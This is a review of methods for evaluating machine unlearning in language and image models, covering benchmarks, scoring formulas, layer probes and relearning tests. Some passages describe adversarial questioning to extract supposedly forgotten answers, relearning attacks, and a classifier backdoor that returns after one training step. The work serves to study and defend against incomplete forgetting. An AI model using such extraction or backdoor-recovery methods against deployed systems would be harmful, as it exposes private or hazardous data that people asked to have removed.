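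Conflicts between tasks increased the movement. When the share of conflict components rose from 6% to 16%, the attention distance rose from 1.44 to 1.67 and attention stability fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The amount of training data hardly affected the distance. The effect of conflicts is a concern for CLUE, which found conflicts in over 40% of components for most of its combinations.

### Choosing by circuit or at random

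*Navigating by Old Maps* compares training a circuit with training randomly chosen components, which the CLUE experiments do not. On arithmetic and four other tasks, Chen and colleagues trained either all of Mistral-7B, the 800 components in a circuit found beforehand, or 800 random components with the same proportions of attention and MLP. Training either set of 800 gave higher accuracy than training the whole model, but the circuit did not do substantially better than the random components, so most of the benefit seems to come from training fewer weights.

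Training with the other components frozen also changed the circuits more than ordinary training did. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the frozen components would have become necessary, so the remaining ones must change more to compensate.

They then varied the circuit's size from 500 to 4,000 components in the arithmetic test. They say that the circuit overtakes random selection at about 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total. The figures hardly support even this, because accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 with circuits and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random components. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 0.24 and 0.27 in both cases. Its questions have four options, so the model was guessing, and the experiment could not show which method preserved the task better.

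### Why unlearning may be a favorable case

Chen and colleagues argue that localization looks effective in unlearning research because most studies remove facts, which depend mainly on the more stable MLP layers. Their unlearning test gives this some support, since the circuit's advantage over random components was larger when removing hazardous biology than when removing induction.

The circuit measures fit the same explanation. Training only the circuit's components gave an MLP distance of 0.74 for biology and 1.11 for induction, while training random components gave 0.96 and 1.05. Choosing components by circuit therefore reduced movement in the MLP layers for biology but not for induction.

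The advantage for biology is still small, and forget efficacy was already near the 0.75 that guessing would give. A map drawn before training may be more accurate for facts than for skills, but these results do not show that it helps much.

Unlearning has another advantage over teaching a model something new, because the circuit for the unwanted answer exists before training starts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, circuits moved less for tasks the model had already mastered. Removing Paulsen's birthplace meets both conditions, since the birthplace is a fact and the model already knows it.

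### Predicting the circuit after training

If circuits go out of date during training, one could look for the circuit that the model will have afterward. Chen and colleagues tried the most direct version of this for arithmetic. They trained the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only those components. This gave substantially better accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA, but it requires a complete training run to decide which components to train.

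Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, replaced that run with an estimate. They train the model on 1% of the data for one pass at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, which changes the weights by a small amount Δθ. They assume that full training would continue in roughly the same direction, K times as far. A component with effect E(θ) before training should then have an effect afterward of about

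E(θ) + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here S is the gradient of the component's effect with respect to the model's weights. The formula averages the gradients at the start and the estimated end, then multiplies that average by the distance between the two points. Since nobody knows the right K in advance, the method averages the result over ten values of K.

The next table compares ways of choosing which 20% of Mistral-7B's weights to train. The figures are accuracies on the task the model had to learn.

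| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Important before training | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Important after the small trial step | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Predicted to be important after full training | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Choosing weights by their importance before training was no better than choosing them at random for logic, but it was 12 points better for arithmetic. Importance measured before training can therefore be somewhat useful even for a skill. The trial step accounts for most of the further gain on arithmetic, although it changes the model very little.

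The same paper used CLUE as a baseline. On arithmetic, which is a hard test for a method designed to remove answers, CLUE reached 52.8% and WAGLE reached 66.4%. CLUE preserved slightly more of the model's general abilities, at 53.2% against 51.2%.

Chen and colleagues tested their prediction method only on learning, so its value for unlearning is unknown. It could help where unlearning requires the model to learn new behavior. The circuit that produces "Tromsø" exists before training, but a circuit for refusing questions about Paulsen's birthplace may not, and training may build it from components that CLUE has frozen.

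## Measuring forgetting and retention from a model's answers

A model can score low on a forget set without having forgotten the subject, as CLUE's cybersecurity tests illustrate. The choice of questions and the way researchers score the answers determine what a test can show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that no score of this kind can reveal everything a network still stores. But a request like Edith Paulsen's mainly concerns the model's outputs, and nearly every unlearning paper reports such scores.

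### What the benchmarks contain

For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 4,000 question-answer pairs about them. Researchers first train a language model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can learn the facts only from this training. Producing a retrained reference model also takes little compute, because researchers only have to train the same starting model on the other authors. In a first attempt, most of the invented authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title. Maini and colleagues then set each author's birthplace, birth year and genre in advance to make the facts harder to guess.

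The forget set has 40, 200 or 400 questions. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three other test sets, with 400 questions about retained authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about the world in general.

In TOFU the model must forget everything about an author. Paulsen wants it to forget one fact and keep the rest. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, using models that take both images and text. They removed one attribute, such as the person's school, from an invented profile and asked about the others. Keeping the remaining facts about the same person proved harder than keeping facts about other people.

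*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text. In one task, the model must forget BBC articles published after August 2023, by which time the original model had already been released. In the other, it must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the content of a fan encyclopedia about them. *MUSE* sets six requirements. The model should not reproduce the forgotten text word for word, answer questions about it or reveal that it was trained on it. It should keep its other knowledge, and unlearning should still work for large forget sets and repeated requests.

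Their privacy score, PrivLeak, comes from a membership inference attack. Let AUC be the probability that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it has never seen. Then

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of edited model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to chance. The original model's AUC was about 0 because it scored nearly every forget-set passage as more familiar, which gives a PrivLeak of about −100. A score near +100 means that the forgotten passages look suspiciously unfamiliar. Here are some of the results for the news task.

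| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |

Gradient ascent produced the best privacy score among the edited models, but only because it destroyed the model. NPO with the ordinary retain loss almost eliminated quotation and left most of the knowledge in place. A score of zero would be the wrong target for data removal, because the retrained model still scored 33.1 on questions about articles it had never seen. Retained knowledge fell as Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. It also fell over four successive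 unlearning requests. Newer methods can do better on privacy. *GROM* (2026), which edits the model without a training run, reached a PrivLeak of −3.8 on the news task.

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers apply it to ordinary released models, which have no retrained version to serve as a reference, so they compare accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing. OpenUnlearning is a software framework for running TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with the same tools. When Dorna and colleagues described it in 2025, it had nine unlearning methods and sixteen measures of forgetting, and it let researchers use a measure from one benchmark on another.

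### Scoring a single answer

MUSE and TOFU both use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. Similar phrasing can raise the score even when the facts are wrong. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU's questions about invented authors even before it was trained on them, compared with 0.98 afterward.

OpenUnlearning adds two scores that work on tokens. *Exact memorization* is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first when it has the question and all the correct tokens before that point. *Extraction strength* measures how little of the answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest exactly:

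extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|

Here |y| is the answer's length and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower means more forgetting.

Suppose the old answer is "Edith Paulsen was born in the coastal city of Tromsø", and each word is one token. One edited model starts with "I don't know". Given "Edith Paulsen", it continues with "is" instead of "was", but given "Edith Paulsen was", it completes the sentence correctly. A second model gets every word right except the last, where it puts "Bergen".

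| Edited model | Words ranked first | Exact memorization | Opening words needed | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but can finish the sentence | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Names the wrong city | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |

Exact memorization rates the model that still produces "Tromsø" as having forgotten more than the one that doesn't. Extraction strength ranks the two correctly, but it can give a model a low score because of one word choice. A model that knew the city but always wrote "town" instead of "city" would need the first eight words of the answer to reproduce the rest, and would score only 0.2.

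### Forget quality

TOFU's main score for forgetting compares the edited model with a retrained reference. It starts from the *truth ratio*, which Maini and colleagues compute for each question from a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style:

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

The truth ratio divides the probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. The correct answer is reworded because training has made its original wording unusually probable. Raising each probability to the power 1/length gives the typical probability of one token, so long answers don't look unlikely just because of their length. If a typical token has a probability of 0.8 in the correct answer and 0.4 in a wrong one, the ratio is 0.5. If the model doesn't know the fact, the ratio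 should be closer to 1. Dorna and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different formula, the correct answer's share of the two probabilities, so figures from the two formulas are not comparable.

*Forget quality* is the result of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these ratios. For each model, the researchers plot the share of forget-set questions whose ratio falls below each possible value. The test takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves, D, and converts it into a p-value, roughly the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models' ratios came from the same distribution. For two sets of N ratios, the formula in the TOFU paper's appendix gives approximately

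p ≈ 2·exp(−N·D²)

A high p-value counts as good forgetting, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful. But a high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, and a test with few questions can miss a real one. A gap of 0.2 gives p ≈ 0.40 with TOFU's 40-question forget set and p ≈ 0.0000002 with its 400-question set, so scores from forget sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

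Even with this lenient test, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05 on the smallest task. Some did on the larger tasks, but the models had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish can score well because it assigns equally low probabilities to correct and wrong answers. This is one reason to report forget quality together with a measure of what the model can still do.

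### Why utility is a harmonic mean

TOFU's *model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For each of the three sets of questions outside the forget set, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L and a version of the truth ratio in which higher is better.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on retained authors, 0.9 on real authors and 0.1 on general facts. The ordinary average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63, which looks like moderate damage. The harmonic mean is

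3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 3 / 12.2 = 0.25

The low score dominates because its reciprocal is so large. This is appropriate because a chatbot that has lost most of its general knowledge is less than 63% as useful as before. But one low score can also hide changes in the others. Raising both 0.9s to 1.0 would increase the result only from 0.245 to 0.25.

### Which scores detect knowledge

Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures. They trained 30 models on the facts in a TOFU forget set, presented in varied formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good measure should give the first group higher scores. A measure's *faithfulness* is the probability that it scores a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so a faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than chance.

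The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95. Extraction strength scored 0.92, exact memorization 0.90 and ROUGE 0.79. The probability of a reworded correct answer scored 0.71.

Dorna and colleagues then checked whether measures that showed successful forgetting still showed it after small changes to the model. One change was quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory and cannot add knowledge. Extraction strength scored 0.95 out of 1 for stability under quantization, while two of the membership inference measures scored 0.48. After combining these results with a relearning test, they ranked extraction strength first overall. These tests have the same limits as their comparison of losses, but they give some reason to distrust a paper that reports only ROUGE or only a privacy attack.

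### Asking about the same fact in other ways

A good score can still mislead if the questions are too similar to those in the training data. TOFU's original tests reused the training questions word for word, and Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which simply rewording the questions raised an unlearned model's score tenfold.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a benchmark called SUITE to test this on real events. For each of four topics, they list 25 facts and ask about each one in three ways. One topic is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and a reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question refers only to "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has fifteen versions, and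 a fact counts as forgotten only if no version gets the model to reveal it.

They also wrote four kinds of questions that the model should still answer. The first kind covers the most closely related topics, such as the shuttle's earlier flights. The second copies the form of a forget question, for example by asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. The third reuses a word from a forget question, for example by asking how deep the Challenger Deep in the Pacific is. The fourth tests general knowledge.

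In one experiment, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the *Challenger* disaster, using only direct questions about the disaster and questions on related topics that the model should still answer. The table gives the percentage of facts about the disaster that the model still revealed, followed by its accuracy on the questions it should still answer. JensUn++ is their method, which trains the model to refuse even after it has begun the old answer.

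| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | General knowledge | Same form | Same word | Closest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 |

Indirect questions brought the total retained after RMU back to 80%, although direct questions alone would suggest that RMU had removed nearly everything. The reverse questions are weaker evidence, because a model can name the shuttle that broke apart after liftoff without retaining the fact that this took 73 seconds.

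Tests of general knowledge can miss damage to related topics. NPO and RMU barely changed general knowledge, but RMU left the model unable to answer any question on the closest topic. The model had evidently learned to react to the name, since its output broke down at every capitalized "Challenger" but not at lowercase "challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", it repeated the word "Answer". Maini and colleagues had seen milder damage to related knowledge in TOFU. As gradient difference removed knowledge of 10 invented authors, scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts.

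Training on SUITE's broader questions improved most methods. The share of facts that at least one question could elicit fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 16% to 4% for gradient difference. Accuracy on all retained questions rose from 24% to 45% for gradient difference but did not improve for NPO. After RMU, every fact could still be elicited. Many failures that seem to come from the loss function therefore come partly from the training questions.

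A low forget score also doesn't show what the model outputs instead. After Llama-3.2-3B had unlearned all four topics in turn, 84% of its answers to forget questions were gibberish with gradient difference, 25% with NPO and none with JensUn++. Some of the other methods' replies contained invented, damaging statements about real people, which would not be an improvement for someone in Max Schrems's position.

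### Removing a scientific claim

Scientific claims are a harder case than dates and names because many kinds of questions depend on the same claim. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote up to eight questions per claim, in formats such as true/false and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. They then trained a model to forget one set and tested it on both, because accuracy should fall on both sets if the training had removed the claim itself.

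| Model and claims | Method | Accuracy on trained set | Accuracy on other set | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama, computer science | Gradient difference | 94% → 74% | 78% → 80% | 65% → 63% |
| OLMo, retracted papers | Gradient difference | 85% → 44% | 88% → 55% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama, medicine | NPO with retain loss | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% | 65% → 47% |

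In the first two rows, the models lost the answers to particular questions but kept the claim. Paul and colleagues found this in most of their tests. In the last row, accuracy fell almost as far on the other set as on the trained one, but the general knowledge score also fell by 17 points, so the method probably removed much more than the claims. The third row looks better, with a clear drop on both sets and little loss of general knowledge. All of these figures are harder to interpret because a model that has no information about a claim will still get about half of the true/false questions right by guessing.

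### Photographs and older knowledge

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three faults in earlier evaluations of unlearning in models that also take images. Researchers often test on the same examples they used for unlearning, mostly remove invented facts that they have just trained into the model, and often run every method with the same settings.

The first fault matters more for images than for text because one landmark can appear in countless different photographs. When Chew and colleagues tested models on new photographs and questions, the models often scored higher on the forget set and lower on the retain set than they had on the training examples. Results also depended on whether a question showed the subject or named it. After RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten subjects fell from 75%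 to 5%. When the same kind of question named the subject in text, accuracy fell only from 80% to 74%.

To examine the second fault, they compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones. With NPO, the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. They also point out that recently added facts can be removed without harming anything else by restoring the earlier model. For knowledge from the original training, they prove under certain assumptions that forgetting must harm something else. TOFU and MUSE both add the knowledge shortly before removing it, so their results probably overstate how well unlearning would work for requests like Paulsen's.

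The choice of settings can even reverse a ranking. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat a method that combines gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, but at 0.00005 RMU clearly lost. When Chew and colleagues tuned each of nine methods separately, plain gradient difference came first on one model and second on the other, while NPO came last on both.

### When someone tries to get the answer back

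The tests described so far use ordinary questions. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst also used adversarial questions, meant to draw out the forgotten answer. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four training methods to TOFU's smallest task and measured how often the edited models leaked forgotten answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Adversarial tests that leaked |
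|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Three methods came close to a perfect forget quality but reduced leaks by only 12 to 15 percentage points. This is partly because forget quality compares the probabilities a model assigns to correct and wrong answers, not the answers it writes. Two models can have similar probability ratios overall even if one of them still states the facts when asked. The small forget set also makes the statistical test easier to pass, although the same three methods scored at least 0.94 on the 400-question task, where Gupta and colleagues did not measure leaks.

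By contrast, when Peleg and colleagues added adversarial questions to SUITE, the share of revealed facts rose by at most two points. But they had already tested each fact with 45 ordinary questions and counted it as revealed after a single failure. The models had also trained on more varied questions. Ordinary rewording might therefore also have revealed much of what Gupta and colleagues recovered.

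The Microsoft study tested only one 3-billion-weight model, with 40 questions about two invented authors. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, he or she agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. A model that had never trained on the two authors might also appear to leak by inventing plausible answers. Running the same tests on a model retrained without the two authors would show how much of the 72.8% is surviving knowledge and how much is lenient scoring.

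## Checking whether the knowledge is still inside the model

Better questions can expose knowledge that a simple test misses, but even a perfect set of questions would examine only a model's outputs. The proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that this is not enough rests on a simple construction. Let f be the original model and g any other model, such as one that someone retrained without the pages giving Edith Paulsen's birthplace. For an input x, write h_f(x) and h_g(x) for the activations in each model's last hidden layer, and suppose that g computes its output as V·h_g(x) + b. Now build a new model whose last hidden layer contains both lists of activations, and connect the list from f to the output with weights of zero:

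output = V·h_g(x) + 0·h_f(x) + b = g(x)

The new model matches the retrained one on every input, including adversarial prompts, so it gets the same accuracy and the same result in a membership inference attack. But its last hidden layer also holds everything the original's did, so a probe can find "Tromsø" there at least as well as before.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a model for handwritten digits. Its outputs were identical to those of a network retrained without the digit 3, yet a linear probe for that digit explained 86% of the variation, compared with 84% in the original network.

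The proof requires a network with room for the extra activations. Without that room, outputs can sometimes be enough to tell whether the knowledge remains. For example, if an auditor knows a model's features but not its final linear layer, enough outputs determine that layer completely. The proof also shows only that knowledge can remain hidden in a model this way. Finding out whether ordinary unlearning methods produce such models requires experiments on the network's internals.

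### What a probe should find

The proper target for a probe is its score on a model trained without the forgotten data, which can be far above zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers without any pictures of cats, then trained a new final layer on those networks' features. The new layer still recognized 65–67% of cats. When they instead applied a projection edit to a network that had trained on cats, a new final layer recognized none. A target of zero would therefore favor the edit, even though it erased far more than retraining does.

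They measure the distance from retraining with *ProbeGap*. At each layer,

ProbeGap = |probe score of the edited network − average probe score of the retrained networks|

The gap for the cats is about 66 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap for a network that retains hidden knowledge and one that has lost too much, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report the range of the retrained networks' scores. They choose the probe in advance and test every layer, because an unlearning method could leave hidden information in a layer that nobody examined.

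In another experiment, they used 14 methods to remove the digit 3 from a small classifier. Nearly all cut accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, so the usual test could not rank them. On the probes, gradient-based methods generally scored above the range of the retrained models, and projection edits scored below it. No approximate method fell within that range on every probe.

A small ProbeGap means only that one kind of probe found little difference. The measure also requires retraining several networks, which takes little compute for handwritten digits but far too much for a large chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test any language models.

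### A backdoor that returns after one step

In the backdoor experiment, the one-layer edit cut the attack's success rate to 7.8% or less. The table gives probe scores and the effect of one more training step after edits to the last layer, for three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Probe just before the edited layer | Same probe, clean network | Attack success after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
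| White patch | 94% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Faint noise image | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Slight warp | 73% | 2.4% | 76% |

For the noise image, the probe is weak evidence that the backdoor is still in the network, because it also scored 58% on a network that had never contained the backdoor. The training step gives clearer evidence, because the attack returned in the edited networks after one to ten steps, while clean networks stayed at 1–2%. The attack took slightly longer to return when the edit was to a middle layer.

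Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether the few doctored images in this step had simply taught the network a new attack. They tried a new trigger of the same type, and it reached only 1–6% after one step, so the network must have kept something specific to the old trigger.

### Networks whose knowledge is readable

In a large network, it is hard to interpret what a probe finds because nobody knows exactly how the network stores a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks whose knowledge they could read directly from the weights. Each network learned to tell whether a logic formula was true. A short example is

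(A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (D ∧ E ∧ F)

This is an OR of ANDs, whereas CLUE's CNF formulas are ANDs of ORs. Each clause in parentheses stands for one piece of knowledge. The formulas in the experiments had four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables. After training, some neurons in the first layer have clearly positive weights on all the variables of a clause and push the output towards "true" when that clause is satisfied. Others suppress false positives, which occur when many variables are true but no clause is satisfied.

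Erasing a clause means making the network stop outputting "true" when only that clause is satisfied, while it still outputs "true" when any other clause is. Kodama and colleagues compared gradient ascent with two other methods. In the *task vector* method, they trained a copy of the network to recognize the clause more strongly, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights. In *distillation*, they trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the old network's outputs on data without the unwanted clause.

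They then trained each edited network further, for up to 60 epochs (passes over the data), and counted the clause as recovered once the network recognized 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The medians below cover only the runs in which the clause was recovered.

| Erasure | Further training on | Recovered, separate variables | Median epochs | Recovered, shared variables | Median epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
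| Gradient ascent | Erased clause | 100% | 7 | 100% | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 46% | 37 | 83% | 25 |
| Task vector | Erased clause | 100% | 10 | 100% | 5 |
| Task vector | Other clauses | 83% | 14 | 100% | 6 |
| Distillation | Erased clause | 100% | 17 | 100% | 14 |
| Distillation | Other clauses | 0% | – | 6% | 59 |

After gradient ascent, the erased clause came back in 46% of runs, even though the further training never used it. After distillation, the clause never came back when each clause had its own variables. When clauses shared variables, it came back in 6% of runs, right at the end of the allowed time. The distilled networks also failed to recover the clause within 60 epochs when trained on all the clauses, including the erased one. They apparently had to learn it from scratch.

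The 80% threshold does not count false positives, so a network that started answering "true" more often in general could also pass. This might explain some of the recoveries from other clauses, although the same training had almost no such effect on the distilled networks.

The clause may have returned so easily after gradient ascent and the task vector method because they barely changed the weights and left its pattern in place. Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the original and edited weights, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For formulas with separate variables, the distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after the task vector method. After distillation it was about 1, but part of that may reflect only the order of the neurons, because a new network could store the same clauses in different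 places. The recovery results are therefore better evidence that distillation removed the clause.

### Does further training reverse the erasure?

Unrelated training might bring a clause back by accident, since almost any small push could undo such a small edit. Or it might move the weights back along the path that the erasure took. To find out which, Kodama and colleagues took each neuron's weights on one clause's variables. Let d₀ be the difference between the original and erased weights, and d_f the change during further training. They calculated

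parallel fraction = (length of the part of d_f that lies along d₀) / (length of d_f)

Suppose erasure lowers two weights from (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.6), and further training raises them to (0.85, 0.8). The weights have moved by (0.15, 0.2), half of the (0.3, 0.4) needed to undo the erasure. All of this movement is directly toward the original weights, so the fraction is 1. With four to eight weights, movement in a random direction would give an average fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4.

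When the further training used only other clauses, the average fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00 after the task vector method and between 0.77 and 0.99 after gradient ascent. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery reverses the erasure. This is plausible, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, it ignores sign, so training that pushed the weights further from their original values would also score 1. Second, the variables within a clause play nearly identical roles, so most training may change their weights by similar amounts. Erasure and later training could then follow the same line even if the network kept no trace of its earlier state.

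*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Existing methods mostly changed activations along their few dominant directions, and relearning easily reversed those changes. Changes along minor directions were harder to reverse, so the paper's method targets those directions.

### Comparing relearning with retrained networks

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class from an image classifier. They then tested relearning by training the classifier on five images of that class until it recognized 90% of new images of the class. They used ten retrained networks as the control.

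They also compared the networks' activations using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). This score is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of similarities between images, up to an overall scale. The table covers four unlearning methods that had reduced accuracy on the class to nearly zero.

| Network | CKA with retrained networks, forgotten class | Runs that relearned | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes afterward |
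|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than the retrained networks and kept much more of their other abilities, which is good evidence that they had retained useful information. SCRUB's speed is weak evidence of this, because a network that puts every image in the same class would also reach the threshold.

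Amnesiac left the network with activations least like those of a retrained network, yet it was the only method after which the network never relearned the class. Unusual activations can therefore result from destroying information as well as from hiding it. Yong and colleagues accordingly treat a score outside the retrained range as a sign of inconsistency with retraining, but they do not treat a score inside that range as proof of forgetting.

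Relearning results also depend on the task. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed half the images of one class and measured how many epochs each network needed to fit them about as well as the original had. SCRUB needed more than 30 epochs, while a retrained network needed about 17. A method combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained images needed only one, although its accuracy and privacy scores were on average within three points of the retrained network's.

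Knowledge can also resurface without further training. Hsu and colleagues made changes to forgotten images that were too small to notice, and defined *residual knowledge* as

(chance that the unlearned network labels an altered copy correctly) / (chance that a retrained network does)

If the unlearned network correctly labels 60 of 100 altered copies of a forgotten image and the retrained network correctly labels 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned network retains a trace of the image. When the alterations were small, more than 7% of the forgotten images in one dataset showed residual knowledge. Some of this is probably chance, since two retrained networks would also disagree on some altered images. To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues train the network to misclassify the altered copies too, which requires no retrained network.

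### Probing a language model layer by layer

Probes usually predict one of a few labels, but Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built probes that generate answers. For each layer, they copied the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. They kept the rest of the model unchanged and trained the copy on 80% of the forget-set questions to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They tested it on the other 20%.

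When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, Llama-2-7B answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, but a probe four layers from the end gave the correct year, 2005. Probes also recovered more information than the models' outputs revealed on TOFU, the MUSE news articles and WMDP biology. RMU had looked successful with earlier probes that could only choose between multiple-choice options, but probes that could generate free text recovered much more from RMU models. A method can disrupt the ranking of four options without removing the information needed to answer.

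These probes may overstate how much knowledge remained in the models. For Llama-2-7B, each probe has about 131 million weights, so it can learn a good deal by itself. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so some of a probe's training questions may help it predict the test answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the results with the original model, but not with a model retrained without the forgotten data, which would have shown how much a probe can recover when the knowledge was never there.

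Other studies suggest that many methods act too late in the network to remove a fact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations in the first two-thirds of the layers hardly changed after unlearning. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well correct English answers could be read from the middle of the model. The score was still 29.4% after editing layer 30, but 1.5% after editing earlier layers. The answers were read using the model's own final matrix, so a trained probe might have found more.

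### Relearning in language models

Reisizadeh and colleagues also briefly trained the unlearned models on a small part of the forget set. The next table gives the models' scores on the MUSE news articles. PARS is the researchers' own method, which trains a model to defeat probes at several layers.

| Method | Word-for-word recall, before | After | Knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
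| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After the extra training, NPO's word-for-word recall rose from almost nothing to nearly three quarters of the original model's score. But gradient difference and SimNPO ended well above the original model, so the training must have taught them some of the text. Without a retrained model in the same test, we can't tell how much of the recall was newly learned and how much came from knowledge that survived unlearning.

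*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) shows how quickly a model can learn something it has barely seen. The researchers filtered the programming language Rust out of the training data of a model with 7 billion weights, then put it back. At first, 17.6% of the model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. After another 500 million tokens of mixed text, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. To reach each of three levels of accuracy, the filtered model needed only 13% to 28% as much Rust text as the other model. Relearning tests use far less data than this, but they also need a comparison with a model trained with the subject filtered out, because a generally capable model learns a missing subject quickly.

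A stricter test is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask it about others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) applied this test to JensUn, an unlearning method. After 1,000 steps of training on two forgotten topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about three others. Forgetting can therefore survive further training reasonably well, at least when the training data and the test questions cover different topics.

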